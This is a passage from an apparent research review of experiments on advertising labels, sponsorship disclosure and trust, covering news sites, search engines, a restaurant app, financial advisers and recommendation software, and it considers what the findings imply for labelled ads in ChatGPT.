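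*Camouflaged propaganda* (Dai and Luqiu, 2020) found the same pattern with a very different sponsor, using real ads that the Chinese government had bought in the Washington Post and the Telegraph. Trust in the host site declined if people detected the ad. People struggled to tell the ads from news whatever their education or media literacy, whereas in the banking experiment more educated people were more likely to tell the difference.

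### Who notices

In all these comparisons, the people who recognised an ad may have differed in other ways from those who didn't, because researchers can randomly assign labels but can't control who notices them. In the banking experiment, the people who noticed were younger and better educated than the rest. They may also have been more suspicious, more careful or more interested in the news, and any of those traits could affect how they rate a publisher.

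Comparing readers who recognised an ad with those who didn't can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 people read a labelled ad that changes nobody's opinion of the publisher. Of these, 200 are sceptics who would rate any publisher's credibility at 3.8, and the other 800 would rate it at 4.6. Sceptics look harder for ads, so 60 of them recognise this one, compared with 30 of the others. The average rating is then 4.07 among the 90 people who recognised the ad and 4.48 among the 910 who didn't. Although the ad had no effect, the gap of 0.41 points is not far from the 0.53 that Amazeen and Wojdynski found.

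The bias could also make the fall look too small. If the people who recognised the banking ad already liked journalism more than average, they would probably have rated the publisher higher than other readers did had they seen no ad. The true fall among them would then be larger than 0.53 points. But they also felt colder towards advertising than people who missed the ad (34 against 46 on the 100-point scale), and if they had disliked it before the experiment, that may have exaggerated the fall. The averages don't show which bias was stronger.

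Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing everyone who saw a clear label with everyone who saw a vague one, whether or not they noticed it. But few people do notice. In the banking experiment, the clearest wording raised recognition by 8.6 percentage points over the vaguest. If recognising the ad does lower credibility by 0.53 points, the average difference between the two groups would be 0.086 × 0.53, or about 0.05 points. Credibility ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, so an experiment would need more than 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, whereas Amazeen and Wojdynski had about 250 for each wording.

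The null result for the label in Amazeen and Muddiman's experiment is weak evidence that labels are harmless. Few people took in the label, so average trust would hardly have changed even if the label had seriously damaged trust among those who did. A company that runs a popular assistant could easily find 20,000 users for a proper comparison.

### Trust in an ordinary article

A Norwegian experiment randomly varied the label on political native advertising and then measured trust in something that was not sponsored. *How Readers React to Political Native Advertising* (Knudsen and Iversen, 2017) describes the case that prompted it. A local branch of Norway's Labour Party placed a flattering interview with its mayoral candidate in a regional newspaper, with only a very subtle label. The newspaper named the party as the source only after much criticism.

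Knudsen and Iversen showed three groups in a representative survey the headline and introduction of a political article. One group saw an explicit advertising label, one saw a subtle label, and one saw no label, so the article looked like ordinary news. Everyone then read the headline and introduction of a regular news story about the national budget and said how much they trusted this type of political journalism. People who had seen the explicit label reported significantly less trust in political news than those who had seen no label.

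This is negative spillover, measured by comparing whole groups rather than by picking out the people who noticed. Readers couldn't tell the unlabelled version from a genuine news story, so trust with an unnoticed hidden ad (H) had to equal trust with no ad (N). That makes the label effect and the ad effect the same in this design. It also means the experiment can't show what happens when readers discover a hidden ad themselves.

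The effect may be larger for political ads than for ads for products such as running shoes. Knudsen and Iversen argue that political ads are especially damaging because readers expect journalists to keep their distance from politicians and hold them to account. A newspaper that runs an article paid for by a political party gives readers a specific reason to doubt its next political story, whereas a shoe ad gives them much less reason to doubt a report on the budget. By the same logic, the shoe ad should give readers more reason to doubt an article about knees, but Knudsen and Iversen didn't vary how closely the ad and the news story were related.

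A larger American project measured trust in the article that appeared with the ads. *The Effects of Native Advertisement on the U.S. News Industry* (Revel, 2019) studied content recommendation networks, which are companies such as Taboola and Outbrain that fill a box on a news page with links. Some links lead to the publisher's own articles and others to advertisers. Revel used a text classifier trained on people's judgements to estimate how many of the links' headlines were clickbait, meaning headlines written to arouse curiosity and get a click. The estimates were 67% during the 2016 US presidential election and 73% during the 2018 midterms.

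For the experiment, Revel worked with Amir Tohidi, another graduate student at MIT. They chose one article each from CNN, Fox News, *The Atlantic* and the *Sacramento Bee*, a local newspaper in California. They made three versions of each page, one without ads, one with a mixture of general and political ads, and one with political ads only. Each of the 4,767 people who completed the survey read all four articles, two without ads and one with each kind of ad, in random combinations and order. After each article, they rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that it was trustworthy, false, credible, biased and informative.

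Revel used a randomisation test to judge whether a difference could be due to chance. She first subtracted the average rating of articles without ads from the average rating of articles with them. If the ads had no effect, each person would have given the same ratings whichever version they saw. A computer can therefore keep the ratings as they are, repeatedly reshuffle which articles had ads, and recalculate the difference each time. The p-value is the share of reshuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

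Across all four publishers, ads changed the trustworthiness rating by 0.004 points (p = 0.72). The other four ratings changed just as little, and political ads did no more harm than mixed ones. This null result is informative, unlike the one for labels in Amazeen and Muddiman's experiment. The small difference and its p-value imply that the test could have detected an average change of 0.03 or 0.04 points.

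The results for individual publishers were less uniform. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Publisher | Participants who knew it | Effect of ads on "trustworthy" | Effect on "credible" | Effect on "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88% | +0.018 | +0.003 | +0.015 |
| Fox News | 88% | +0.005 | +0.001 | −0.012 |
| *The Atlantic* | 40% | −0.069* | −0.040 | +0.050 |
| *Sacramento Bee* | 22% | +0.075* | +0.062* | −0.089* |

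Ads made readers trust the article in *The Atlantic* slightly less and the one in the *Sacramento Bee* slightly more. Both effects were somewhat larger among people who had passed an initial attention test. Trust in the *Atlantic* article fell mainly among people who already knew the magazine, while trust in the *Sacramento Bee* article rose mainly among people who had never heard of the newspaper. Revel suggests that such ads have become so common that they make an unfamiliar site look like a normal news outlet, whereas readers become more sceptical when they see clickbait in a magazine they consider high-quality. *The Atlantic* removed these ads during her study.

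These differences are all smaller than a tenth of a point, and there are other reasons not to rely on them too heavily. Revel made 20 comparisons, five ratings for each of four publishers, and four had p-values below 0.05, where chance alone would produce about one. Those four results aren't independent, because people answered almost identically when asked whether an article was trustworthy and whether it was credible. The experiment also used only one article per publisher, so it can't separate the effect of the outlet from the effect of the story. CNN's article was about a former nurse accused of a sexual crime, while the one in *The Atlantic* had the headline "Now your groceries see you, too". Readers could have reacted to how the ads looked beside a particular story.

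Revel later ran a second large experiment. According to MIT News' *Understanding how people make sense of information in the information age*, the two experiments together showed that seeing clickbait near an article just once could reduce trust in both the article and the publication. The effect occurred at outlets that 25% to 50% of participants recognised, but not at the best-known ones. *The Atlantic*, recognised by 40% of participants, falls inside that range, and the *Sacramento Bee*, at 22%, falls just below it.

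It makes sense that fame would weaken the effect. In the first experiment, 67% of Democrats and only 31% of Republicans believed that CNN's content was truthful. People with such firm opinions are unlikely to change them because of a box of links. Most people also have an opinion of ChatGPT, so CNN may be the closest comparison. That would suggest that a separate ad beside an answer has little effect on trust in that answer. But people who visited CNN's site in 2019 had seen ads on news sites for years, whereas ads in ChatGPT are new.

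Revel's experiments measure the effect of the ads, not of labelling them. Her average result may differ from the Norwegian one because of where the paid material appeared. Her ads were in a box of links that readers could easily separate from the article, while Knudsen and Iversen's ad took the form of the journalism whose credibility they then measured. If placement explains the difference, paid entries inside an assistant's answer pose a greater risk to trust in its unpaid content than ads beside the answer, although no experiment on news sites has compared the two placements directly.

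### Labels that explain the arrangement

Most labels omit who wrote the ad and whether the sponsor influences the rest of the site. Krouwer, Poels and Paulussen (2019), in *Moving towards transparency for native advertisements on news websites*, tested whether adding these details would help. They recruited 453 people through the networks of undergraduate students and showed them an article about drinking water during exercise on an invented news site. All versions had the label directly below the headline, between two blue lines.

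One version had the words "partner content" and another "Sponsored by Spa Water". The other two also named Spa Water, one with an explanation that the site's journalists had played no part in creating the article, and the other with an explanation that advertising revenue helped pay for the site's journalism.

Recognition of the ad rose from 60% with "partner content" to 77% with the sponsor's name, and to 81% and 86% with the explanations about authorship and revenue. Recognition was far lower in the American experiments. The participants' education may have helped, since three-quarters had a degree, and the blue lines made the label easy to see. Yet only 4% of people who saw "partner content" could recall a label, so most of those who recognised the ad must have done so from its content.

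Krouwer and colleagues then avoided self-selected recognition by telling everyone that the article was an ad and showing them its label again. Participants then rated how transparent the sponsorship was and how credible they found news sites that use such a label. On a seven-point scale, perceived transparency averaged 3.34 for "partner content", 4.16 for the sponsor's name, 4.45 with the explanation about authorship and 4.64 with the one about revenue.

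Although people found the label that only named the sponsor more open, it did not raise the overall credibility of news sites, which was 3.59, compared with 3.64 for "partner content". Both explanations of how the site works raised credibility significantly. It isn't clear which raised it more. Krouwer and colleagues write that the one about authorship did, but the averages they print are higher for the one about revenue, and are identical to those they report for the credibility of advertisers.

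According to the analysis, credibility rose because perceived transparency rose. That is plausible and agrees with what Ju and colleagues found for advertisers, but participants answered both sets of questions in the same sitting, so a good overall impression of the label could have raised both ratings. Every version also contained an ad, so the experiment gives no estimate of the ad's effect. Participants didn't read a second article. They gave an opinion about news sites that use such labels, which may not match how much they would believe a particular story.

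An assistant's equivalent of the authorship explanation would be the line "No sponsor influenced this answer". But participants in this experiment had no way to check the explanation, and a site whose journalists did write the ads could have printed the same one. Amazeen and Muddiman reported that a growing number of publications, including magazines owned by Condé Nast and Time Inc., were using editorial staff to create native ads.

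## Studies of paid results in search engines and apps

For more than two decades, search engines have shown paid and unpaid results for the same query on one page. If the runner searches for "knee pain running downhill", a few labelled ads may appear above the unpaid results. Because so many people choose between the two, researchers can test ads and labels on real users, sometimes millions of them. These studies mostly record clicks, phone calls and return visits, which aren't direct measures of trust.

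### Who can tell an ad from a search result

Early research found that many people were confused about paid search results. Edelman and Gilchrist (2012), in *Advertising Disclosures*, cite a 2005 Pew survey in which only 38% of search engine users knew that some results were paid and others weren't. Fewer than half of those who knew said they could always tell which were which. In interviews for an earlier study by Consumer WebWatch, one person said that "sponsored sounds like charity".

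People don't seem to have become much better at recognising search ads after ten years of practice. In *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure*, Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues (2017) asked a representative sample of 1,000 German internet users to distinguish ads from unpaid results in screenshots of Google pages. Only 1.3% marked every area correctly, according to *Advertisement identification on search engine result pages* (2019). This is a harsh measure, since anyone who missed a single area counted as having failed.

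Lewandowski, Sünkler and Kerkmann (2017), in *Are Ads on Google Search Engine Results Pages Labeled Clearly Enough?*, compared people's choices on two versions of a Google results page, one with ads and one without. People who couldn't mark ads correctly chose ads significantly more often. Some presumably mistook the ads for ordinary results, but people who know little about search engines may also be more likely to click whatever comes first.

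Schultheiß and Lewandowski (2021) surveyed 2,012 German internet users and found that those who knew less about search engines were more likely to trust Google. This shows that high trust in a service with labelled ads may partly reflect not having understood the labels. These less informed users resemble the naive user in the Bayesian example, whose trust fell on learning that the assistant had sponsors, but a survey taken at one moment can't show whether their trust in Google would also fall if they learned how it makes money.

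### What clearer labels change

The FTC commissioned research in 2014 and 2015 on whether better labels would help people recognise ads, and published it in 2017 as "Blurred Lines". Researchers tracked the eye movements of 48 people looking at eight sets of web pages, half from search engines and half from media sites, according to Manatt's *FTC Tests How Blurred the Ad Lines Are*. One group saw the original labels and another saw labels that the researchers had made more prominent, legible or clear. The FTC concluded that such changes can greatly increase the likelihood that people recognise ads. The study had too few participants to estimate the size of the improvement well, and it did not examine trust.

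Search engines made their ad labels fainter. In 2013 the FTC asked them to set ads apart with more prominent shading, a border or both. About two years later, Search Engine Land's *After FTC Guidelines, Ad Demarcations In Search Engine Results Have Become More Muted* reported that almost all the shading had gone.

Edelman and Gilchrist's experiment suggests a commercial reason. They gave participants a browser window that loaded real search results but changed the ad labels, so that each person saw one label throughout, either "Sponsored links", "Ads" or "Paid Advertisement". Participants had to find three websites that sold a particular inflatable mattress, and then name three treatments for leukaemia. The analysis kept 449 of the 723 people who finished, and excluded the others mainly because they had clicked on nothing in the window or had seen no ads.

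After adjustment for age, education, income and other characteristics, people who saw "Paid Advertisement" clicked 25% fewer ads than those who saw "Sponsored links" and 27% fewer than those who saw "Ads". The 27% difference depends heavily on the adjustment. The unadjusted averages over both tasks were 1.90 ads with "Paid Advertisement" and 1.99 with "Ads", a difference of 4%. The comparison with "Sponsored links" depends less on the adjustment, since the difference was 18% without it.

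A drop in ad clicks could mean that people understood the label or that it scared them away from useful ads. Edelman and Gilchrist favour the first explanation because people who saw "Paid Advertisement" also reported more accurately how many ads they had clicked. The label had its largest effects on people with less education and less online experience. Among those without a college degree, it cut ad clicks by 31%, to about the same level as among graduates.

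The experiment's closest measure of spillover was the number of clicks on unpaid results. In the mattress task, people clicked an average of 4.09 unpaid results when the paid ones were labelled "Sponsored links", 3.97 when they were labelled "Ads" and 3.82 when they were labelled "Paid Advertisement". Edelman and Gilchrist describe the effect as negligible. But with about 150 people in each group, the data can't rule out a fall of a fifth between "Sponsored links" and "Paid Advertisement". Participants also needed three websites to complete the task, so they had to keep clicking even if the label had made them distrust the search engine.

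### Sponsorship labels in a restaurant app

*Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception* (Sahni and Nair, 2016) reports a much larger experiment, which compared labelled ads with unlabelled ads and no ads. Sahni and Nair worked with Zomato, a restaurant-search company whose Android app had never carried ads. Over about six weeks in 2014, they randomly assigned 265,975 users, mostly in large cities in South Asia and the Middle East, to six versions of the app. One had no ads. The other five inserted listings for restaurants that had paid to advertise on Zomato's website, always in the same positions, and differed only in their labelling.

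Sahni and Nair looked at each person's first session in which an ad could appear. They recorded whether the person opened the advertised restaurant's page, through the ad or through its ordinary listing, and whether they then pressed the button to call it.

| Version of the app | Clicked the ad | Opened the restaurant's page | Called the restaurant, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ads | – | 0.83% | 3.0 |
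| Ad without a label | 0.47% | 1.10% | 3.1 |
| "Ad" | 0.51% | 1.15% | 6.8 |
| "Sponsored" | 0.47% | 1.17% | 5.2 |
| "Ad" with a bright highlight | 0.52% | 1.14% | 4.7 |
| "Sponsored" with a bright highlight | 0.57% | 1.26% | 5.8 |

Unlabelled ads brought more people to a restaurant's page but hardly any more calls. With an ordinary label, calls roughly doubled. These rates are imprecise because calls were rare, but the difference between ordinary labels and no label was statistically significant (p < 0.01). Using "Ad" rather than "Sponsored" made no reliable difference, which agrees with Edelman and Gilchrist's comparison of "Ads" and "Sponsored links".

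Sahni and Nair tested whether ordinary labels deceived people by assuming that deceived users would behave as if there were no label, while informed users would behave as if the label were impossible to miss. Calls under the ordinary labels were close to those under the highlighted ones and well above those under no label, so they found no evidence of deception. However, they didn't ask users what they thought the labels meant, and some could have taken "Sponsored" for a recommendation by Zomato. The highlighted labels didn't produce more calls than the ordinary ones, which is evidence against the label having worked just by catching the eye.

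Most of the extra calls came from people who saw the ad but didn't click it, kept looking, and later opened the same restaurant's unpaid listing. Labelling the ad had made that listing more attractive. Among people who reached the restaurant's page without clicking the ad, 4.9% called if the ad was labelled and 2.6% if it wasn't.

This is a narrow kind of positive spillover, because it benefited the advertiser's own listing. Sahni and Nair (2016), in *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?*, explain the effect by treating the ad as a signal of quality. A restaurant that pays to attract new customers will waste its money if they never return, so the payment suggests that it expects them to. Diners can draw this conclusion only if they know the restaurant paid. On this account, they have no reason to think better of other restaurants or of Zomato's ranking.

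There is weaker evidence that labels improved people's choices overall. Across more than 10,000 restaurants, hiding the labels shifted calls towards places with lower ratings, but the pattern as a whole was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

Sahni and Nair argue that clear labels benefit users, advertisers and the platform. That may be true of a restaurant app, but it doesn't necessarily hold for a search engine that charges for each click. If someone sees an ad and later reaches the advertiser's site through the unpaid listing, the advertiser gains a customer and the search engine earns nothing. The "Paid Advertisement" label also reduced clicks on ads, though Edelman and Gilchrist point out that advertisers might bid more for clicks from people who know they are clicking on an ad, which could make up for the lost revenue.

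Sahni and Nair warn against applying their result to ads that annoy people or interrupt what they came to do, such as some advertorials on news sites. Everyone in their experiment was looking for a restaurant, and the ads were for restaurants.

### Making ads less prominent

If labelled ads damaged people's trust in a search engine as a whole, they would probably use it less when its ads were easier to see. Sahni and Zhang (2020) tested this in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages* with 3.3 million American users of an unnamed but widely used search engine. For two months in 2017, half of the users saw the normal page. For the other half, the search engine raised the score that an ad needed to appear in the main column. This moved 17% of the ads there to the side of the page (Kinni, 2024, *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads*). The average number of ads on the whole page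 barely changed, from 4.02 on the normal page to 3.98 on the other.

People who saw the more prominent ads clicked 4.2% more ads and 0.8% fewer unpaid results. They also made 2.47% more searches, but a few extreme accounts produced most of that difference, including one with 200,160 searches that was probably not a person. Without the top 0.05% of accounts, the increase was 0.55%. This is weak evidence that prominent ads made people search more, but strong evidence that they didn't drive people away, because the data make even a 0.1% fall in searches unlikely.

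Sahni and Zhang checked whether people searched more because the ads got in their way. The difference in searches persisted after the experiment ended and both groups saw the same page again. The 50,950 people who had previously used the search engine to look for one of its rivals made about 2.5% more searches when ads were prominent, while the estimated increase for everyone else was almost zero. Those who had looked for a rival knew where else to go, so they should have been the first to leave if the ads were a nuisance.

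The likely reason is that the ads contained information that the unpaid results lacked. Search engines rank a website partly by how many other sites link to it. A new site has few links, however good it is, but it can still appear by advertising. The newest tenth of websites received 10% more traffic when ads were more prominent. People's use of the search engine rose mainly after queries for which the extra ads had attracted clicks, and it rose on later days, as though they had learned that the search engine was worth returning to.

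These results contradict the idea that labelled ads necessarily drive people away. At the level of advertising this search engine had chosen, moving some ads out of sight did not make users more loyal and may have made them slightly less so. However, both groups saw labelled ads, so the experiment compares two versions of a service with ads (two values of L) and does not directly test a service without them (N). It also included few frequent users. The median participant searched only twice in two months and so had little opportunity to grow tired of the ads.

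### Learning that takes months

Advertising can change users' habits too slowly for an ordinary experiment to detect. Companies usually compare two versions of a product with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one version or the other, often for a short time. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) explain in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the effect during the test doesn't always predict the effect once everyone has the new version and has adapted to it. If a search engine adds poor ads, people may click some of them at first but stop looking at ads after a few months.

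Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call this change "ads blindness". The opposite, "ads sightedness", occurs when good experiences make people more likely to interact with ads. The difficulty in measuring either is that a user's behaviour depends both on the page in front of them and on what earlier pages have taught them. Google's researchers separated the two by comparing people with different histories who were looking at the same page:

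1. Divide users at random into two groups and show both the same page for a while, to check that they behave alike.
2. For several weeks or months, show one group more ads and the other the usual number.
3. Give both groups the same page again.
4. Compare how often they click on ads. The pages are now identical, so any remaining difference comes from what people learned in step 2.

This design gives an answer only at the end, and people begin to unlearn the habit as soon as the page changes back. A second design avoids both problems. One group sees the extra ads throughout. Each day, the researchers also show the extra ads, for that day only, to a new group drawn at random from a reserve of users who normally see the usual page. Both groups then see the same kind of page, but only the first has had weeks to get used to it. Plotting the difference between the groups day by day shows how quickly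 people learn and whether the effect is levelling off.

Suppose a search engine shows 10% more ads and people immediately click each ad 3% less often. Total clicks rise by 6.7%, since 1.10 × 0.97 = 1.067, so the change would look profitable in an ordinary A/B test. But suppose that after three months, people who have seen the extra ads throughout click on 4.6% of the ads they see, while people seeing the same page for just one day click on 5.0%. The first group has learned to click less, which cuts clicks by a further 8%. Total clicks are now 1.067 × 0.92 = 0.98 times what they were, so the extra ads lose money.

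According to *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post named after the paper, Google found that it could earn more in the long run by showing fewer ads, so it halved the ads on mobile devices. The post adds that more advertising eventually made people less likely to click or to return.

That result seems to conflict with Sahni and Zhang's, whose users searched slightly more when ads were prominent. The quality of the additional ads could explain the difference. A company that shows more ads has to accept worse ones, and PPC Land's *Google research shows ad auction model shift from CPC to user lifetime value* describes later work at Google in which low-quality ads lead to ads blindness. In Sahni and Zhang's experiment, the ads that moved had already scored highly enough for the main column of the normal page. Alternatively, one company may have been showing too many ads and the other not.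 Neither result supports a general rule that labelled ads drive users away or that they don't.

Ads blindness also differs from distrust. A person who has learned to skip the top of the page may trust the unpaid results below as much as before, or more, because they can reliably avoid the paid ones. But the method would work just as well for measuring trust. A company could show labelled ads to one group of an assistant's users for three months and to another for a single day, then ask both groups the knee question and measure how much they believe the same answer. Any difference would be spillover that had built up over time.

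Measuring the full effect of ads would also require some users who never see them. Facebook has had such a group for years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes using it for a nine-year experiment on how ads affect people's welfare. A company whose assistant has hundreds of millions of users could set aside a similar group at little cost, if it did so before everyone had become used to the ads.

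### From a results page to a single answer

A search engine doesn't write the ads on its results page or the websites listed below them, so a user who gets bad advice from one site can blame that site and open another. ChatGPT writes its entire unpaid answer, even when it links to sources, so a user who doubts the company's motives may doubt every sentence. The search experiments therefore probably understate how much a label could affect trust in an assistant's unpaid content.

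People using a results page can also compare rivals. In the restaurant app, about 85% of those who opened a restaurant's page through its ad then looked at other restaurants in the same session. Each page had a menu, photographs, ratings and reviews from other diners. This may be the main reason the ads did so little harm, since most users would have lost only a moment to a misleading one. The runner can ask ChatGPT a follow-up question, but that answer also comes from ChatGPT.

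The benefit that Sahni and Zhang found could carry over more easily. An assistant that relies on what others have written will tend to overlook a good new shoe company, just as a search engine does, and a labelled ad could bring the company to the user's attention. A separate ad below the answer also doesn't push unpaid content down the page, as ads at the top of a search page do. This argument applies to questions such as which shoes to buy, where a seller may know something that the assistant doesn't, but it is much less relevant to whether the runner should rest for a week.

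The leukaemia task in Edelman and Gilchrist's experiment is the closest search research comes to the knee question. Participants clicked few ads, an average of 0.20 to 0.27 each, and the wording of the label had no detectable effect. Clicks on unpaid results also hardly varied, from 1.14 with "Paid Advertisement" to 1.23 with "Ads". Participants could judge each website by who ran it, whatever they thought of the search engine. A runner who wonders whether an advertiser influenced ChatGPT's advice has no separate source to judge unless they leave the conversation and check.

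## Experiments with advisers, influencers and recommendation software

A client whose financial adviser earns a commission on one fund has much the same problem as the runner. Experiments with human advisers show the effects of disclosing this kind of conflict of interest. Other experiments use recommendation agents, programs that ask what a shopper wants and then suggest products.

### Advisers who exaggerate after a warning

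Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the main experiment, in which 147 students played either advisers or estimators. Advisers closely examined six jars of coins and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion and wrote down their own estimate.

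Estimators always earned more for accurate estimates. In one group, advisers also earned more if the estimate was accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more if the estimate was too high, and in one of these, estimators saw a note in large bold type disclosing this.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
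| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by another $4.00, although their private estimates hardly changed. Estimators seem to have allowed for the conflict, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration. With disclosure, their individual errors grew and their pay fell by about a fifth (p = 0.052), even though their average estimate almost exactly matched the jars' average value of $18.16.

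Students tended to undervalue the coin jars, so an inflated suggestion was sometimes closer to the truth, and discounting it could make an estimate worse. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated what four houses near the campus had sold for. Estimators kept the same adviser for all four rounds, learned some of the real prices along the way, and read the disclosure in the adviser's own handwriting. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average, compared with $236,000 from those with a hidden conflict and $255,000 from those who disclosed their conflict. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make them more accurate. According to Cain, disclosure still affected what both sides earned in much the same way as before.

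Cain offers two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. One is strategic, since an adviser who expects the client to adjust the figure downward can start higher. The other is "moral licensing", in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading a client who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both mechanisms in further studies.

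Part of the problem for clients is that people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, but the warnings had no significant effect.

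A label could make the people who decide how strongly an assistant may promote a sponsor feel licensed to exaggerate, though it doesn't make ChatGPT itself feel that way. Strategic exaggeration can also happen without a person choosing it. If a company adjusts a model to maximise sales and users start to discount labelled recommendations, the adjustment will favour stronger wording for as long as stronger wording sells more. Experiments that change only the label and keep the ad the same can't detect this exaggeration.

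Market pressure might restrain advisers. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and they suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. That argument is stronger for coin jars than for advice about knee pain, because somebody can count the coins, but a runner who recovers after three weeks in new shoes won't know whether the shoes helped.

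Not every laboratory study finds that disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the studies with good results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A "Sponsored" tag on one entry in a list is far less clear, because it shows that somebody paid but not how much difference the payment made.

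### Following advice that one distrusts

Disclosure can also make people more likely to take advice they trust less. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a client, a stranger who had to choose between two lotteries. One lottery had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot study preferred it. Most of the advisers could win something only if the client chose the worse lottery. Some of these advisers had to tell the client this in writing, and others had to keep it secret.

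Among clients whose adviser recommended the worse lottery, 53% took it when they didn't know about the adviser's conflict of interest and 81% when they did. Yet clients who knew agreed less that the adviser had put their interests first (2.86 on a five-point scale, against 3.35). They also felt more uncomfortable about refusing and more pressured to help the adviser. Sah and colleagues call this the "panhandler effect", because an adviser who reveals what they stand to gain is in effect asking for a favour. A second experiment, with prizes worth more than twice as much, produced a larger rise, from 36% to 82%.

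Clients in these experiments could see all the prizes, so they weren't relying on the adviser's knowledge. That makes it easier to recognise when they chose the worse option because they were giving in to social pressure, but it also makes the experiments less like asking for advice about a knee.

Later experiments varied the pressure on clients to follow the advice. When the researchers, rather than the adviser, disclosed the conflict of interest without the adviser's knowledge, 47% of clients followed the bad advice. That rose to 72% when the adviser knew about the disclosure, and to 92% when the adviser made it. Trust was about the same in all three groups. In another experiment, 88% of clients took the worse lottery while the adviser watched, but only 50% stuck with it when they could change their minds in private.

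The panhandler effect should be weak for a separate ad, because a user alone with ChatGPT has nobody to disappoint and the "Sponsored" tag comes from the page rather than from someone hoping for a favour. It could be stronger if an assistant with a name and a voice told the runner that it would earn a commission if they bought the shoes. Either way, trust ratings alone would have misled anyone predicting what Sah and colleagues' clients would do.

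### Bloggers and influencers

Disclosure can also increase persuasion when there is no face-to-face contact, through a different mechanism. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise, which made the blogger more persuasive. Perhaps readers assumed that companies pay only people who know the subject. The effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about the disclosure.

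By contrast, *Effects of Different Sponsorship Disclosure Message Types on Consumers' Trust and Attitudes* reports an online experiment in which disclosure lowered trust in product reviewers overall. Both results could hold if disclosure raises belief in someone's ability but lowers belief in their integrity. People don't much doubt an assistant's ability to compare running shoes, so a label on its ads probably affects their belief in its integrity more.

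MediaCat's *Study: Ads erode creator influence* reports a survey of 303 American Instagram users. The survey associated sponsored posts with a weaker relationship between influencers and their followers (a negative ad effect) and found that transparency could neutralise the damage (a positive label effect). But it did not use random assignment, and the same pattern would appear if followers who already like an influencer are also readier to see that person as open.

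Some influencers state when a post is not sponsored. As with the "TRUE" stamps on news headlines, this could make followers doubt posts that lack the statement. An assistant could avoid this problem by labelling every unpaid answer as not sponsored, provided the label was always true.

### Recommendation software that favours sponsors

Recommendation agents are more like ChatGPT than human advisers are, because they are software and the same program makes both paid and unpaid suggestions. Wang, Xu and Wang (2018) report a laboratory experiment in the United States in *Effects of Recommendation Neutrality and Sponsorship Disclosure on Trust vs. Distrust*. The experiment used neutral agents, which recommended products without regard to sponsorship, and biased agents, which favoured sponsors' products.

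Users trusted the biased agent with labels less than the neutral agent, and distrusted it more. This comparison resembles the ad effect because it is between a labelled commercial service and one without sponsors. However, the sponsors also changed which products the agent recommended, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss of trust, if any, came from the labels and how much from the worse recommendations. If OpenAI keeps its promise of answer independence, ads in ChatGPT won't make its unpaid recommendations worse, so the loss of trust there might be smaller.

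Lower trust in the biased agent was at least partly justified. In an experiment by Schleef (2026), people using personalised recommendation algorithms chose better options when the algorithm served only their interests than when it was biased. The amount they were willing to pay for a better algorithm varied widely.

Wang and colleagues then compared versions of the biased agent that differed in whether they labelled sponsored recommendations and whether they explained unpaid ones. Trust rose only when users got both the labels and the explanations. A second experiment in Hong Kong confirmed the main findings.

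This result suggests combining sponsorship labels with explanations, and there is a plausible reason why both are needed. Suppose an agent suggests four pairs of running shoes, and a sponsor has paid for one. A label on that pair shows that the agent has a commercial motive but gives the runner no reason to believe in the other three. With explanations alone, the runner might learn that a pair suits wide feet or long descents, but not which pair is sponsored. With both, the runner knows which suggestion to discount and has reasons to consider the rest. Wang and colleagues' comparison fits this account but doesn't prove it.

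Unlike the explanations that Krouwer and colleagues added to labels on a news site, those in this remedy are about particular products, and a runner can check some of them. For example, if the assistant recommends a shoe because it is wide, the runner can look up the manufacturer's measurements.

A language model, though, can write a fluent explanation for almost any recommendation, including one that a sponsor paid for. A sponsor can also influence the choice of criteria without the user knowing. For example, an assistant might truthfully explain that a shoe has the thickest sole of the four when a sponsor has paid to make sole thickness the deciding factor. Explanations would then raise trust without making it more warranted. The same worry applies to the original experiment, where the agent that gained trust still favoured its sponsors.

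### Trust and distrust as separate measures

None of the remedies that Wang and colleagues tested significantly reduced distrust of the biased agent. These included labels, explanations and the combination that raised trust.

Trust can rise while distrust stays the same if the two are treated as separate expectations. Trust is then a positive expectation, for example that the agent will find suitable shoes, and distrust is a negative one, for example that it will try to exploit the shopper. A person can hold both expectations or neither. Many questionnaires instead treat trust and distrust as two ends of one scale, so that less of one means more of the other.

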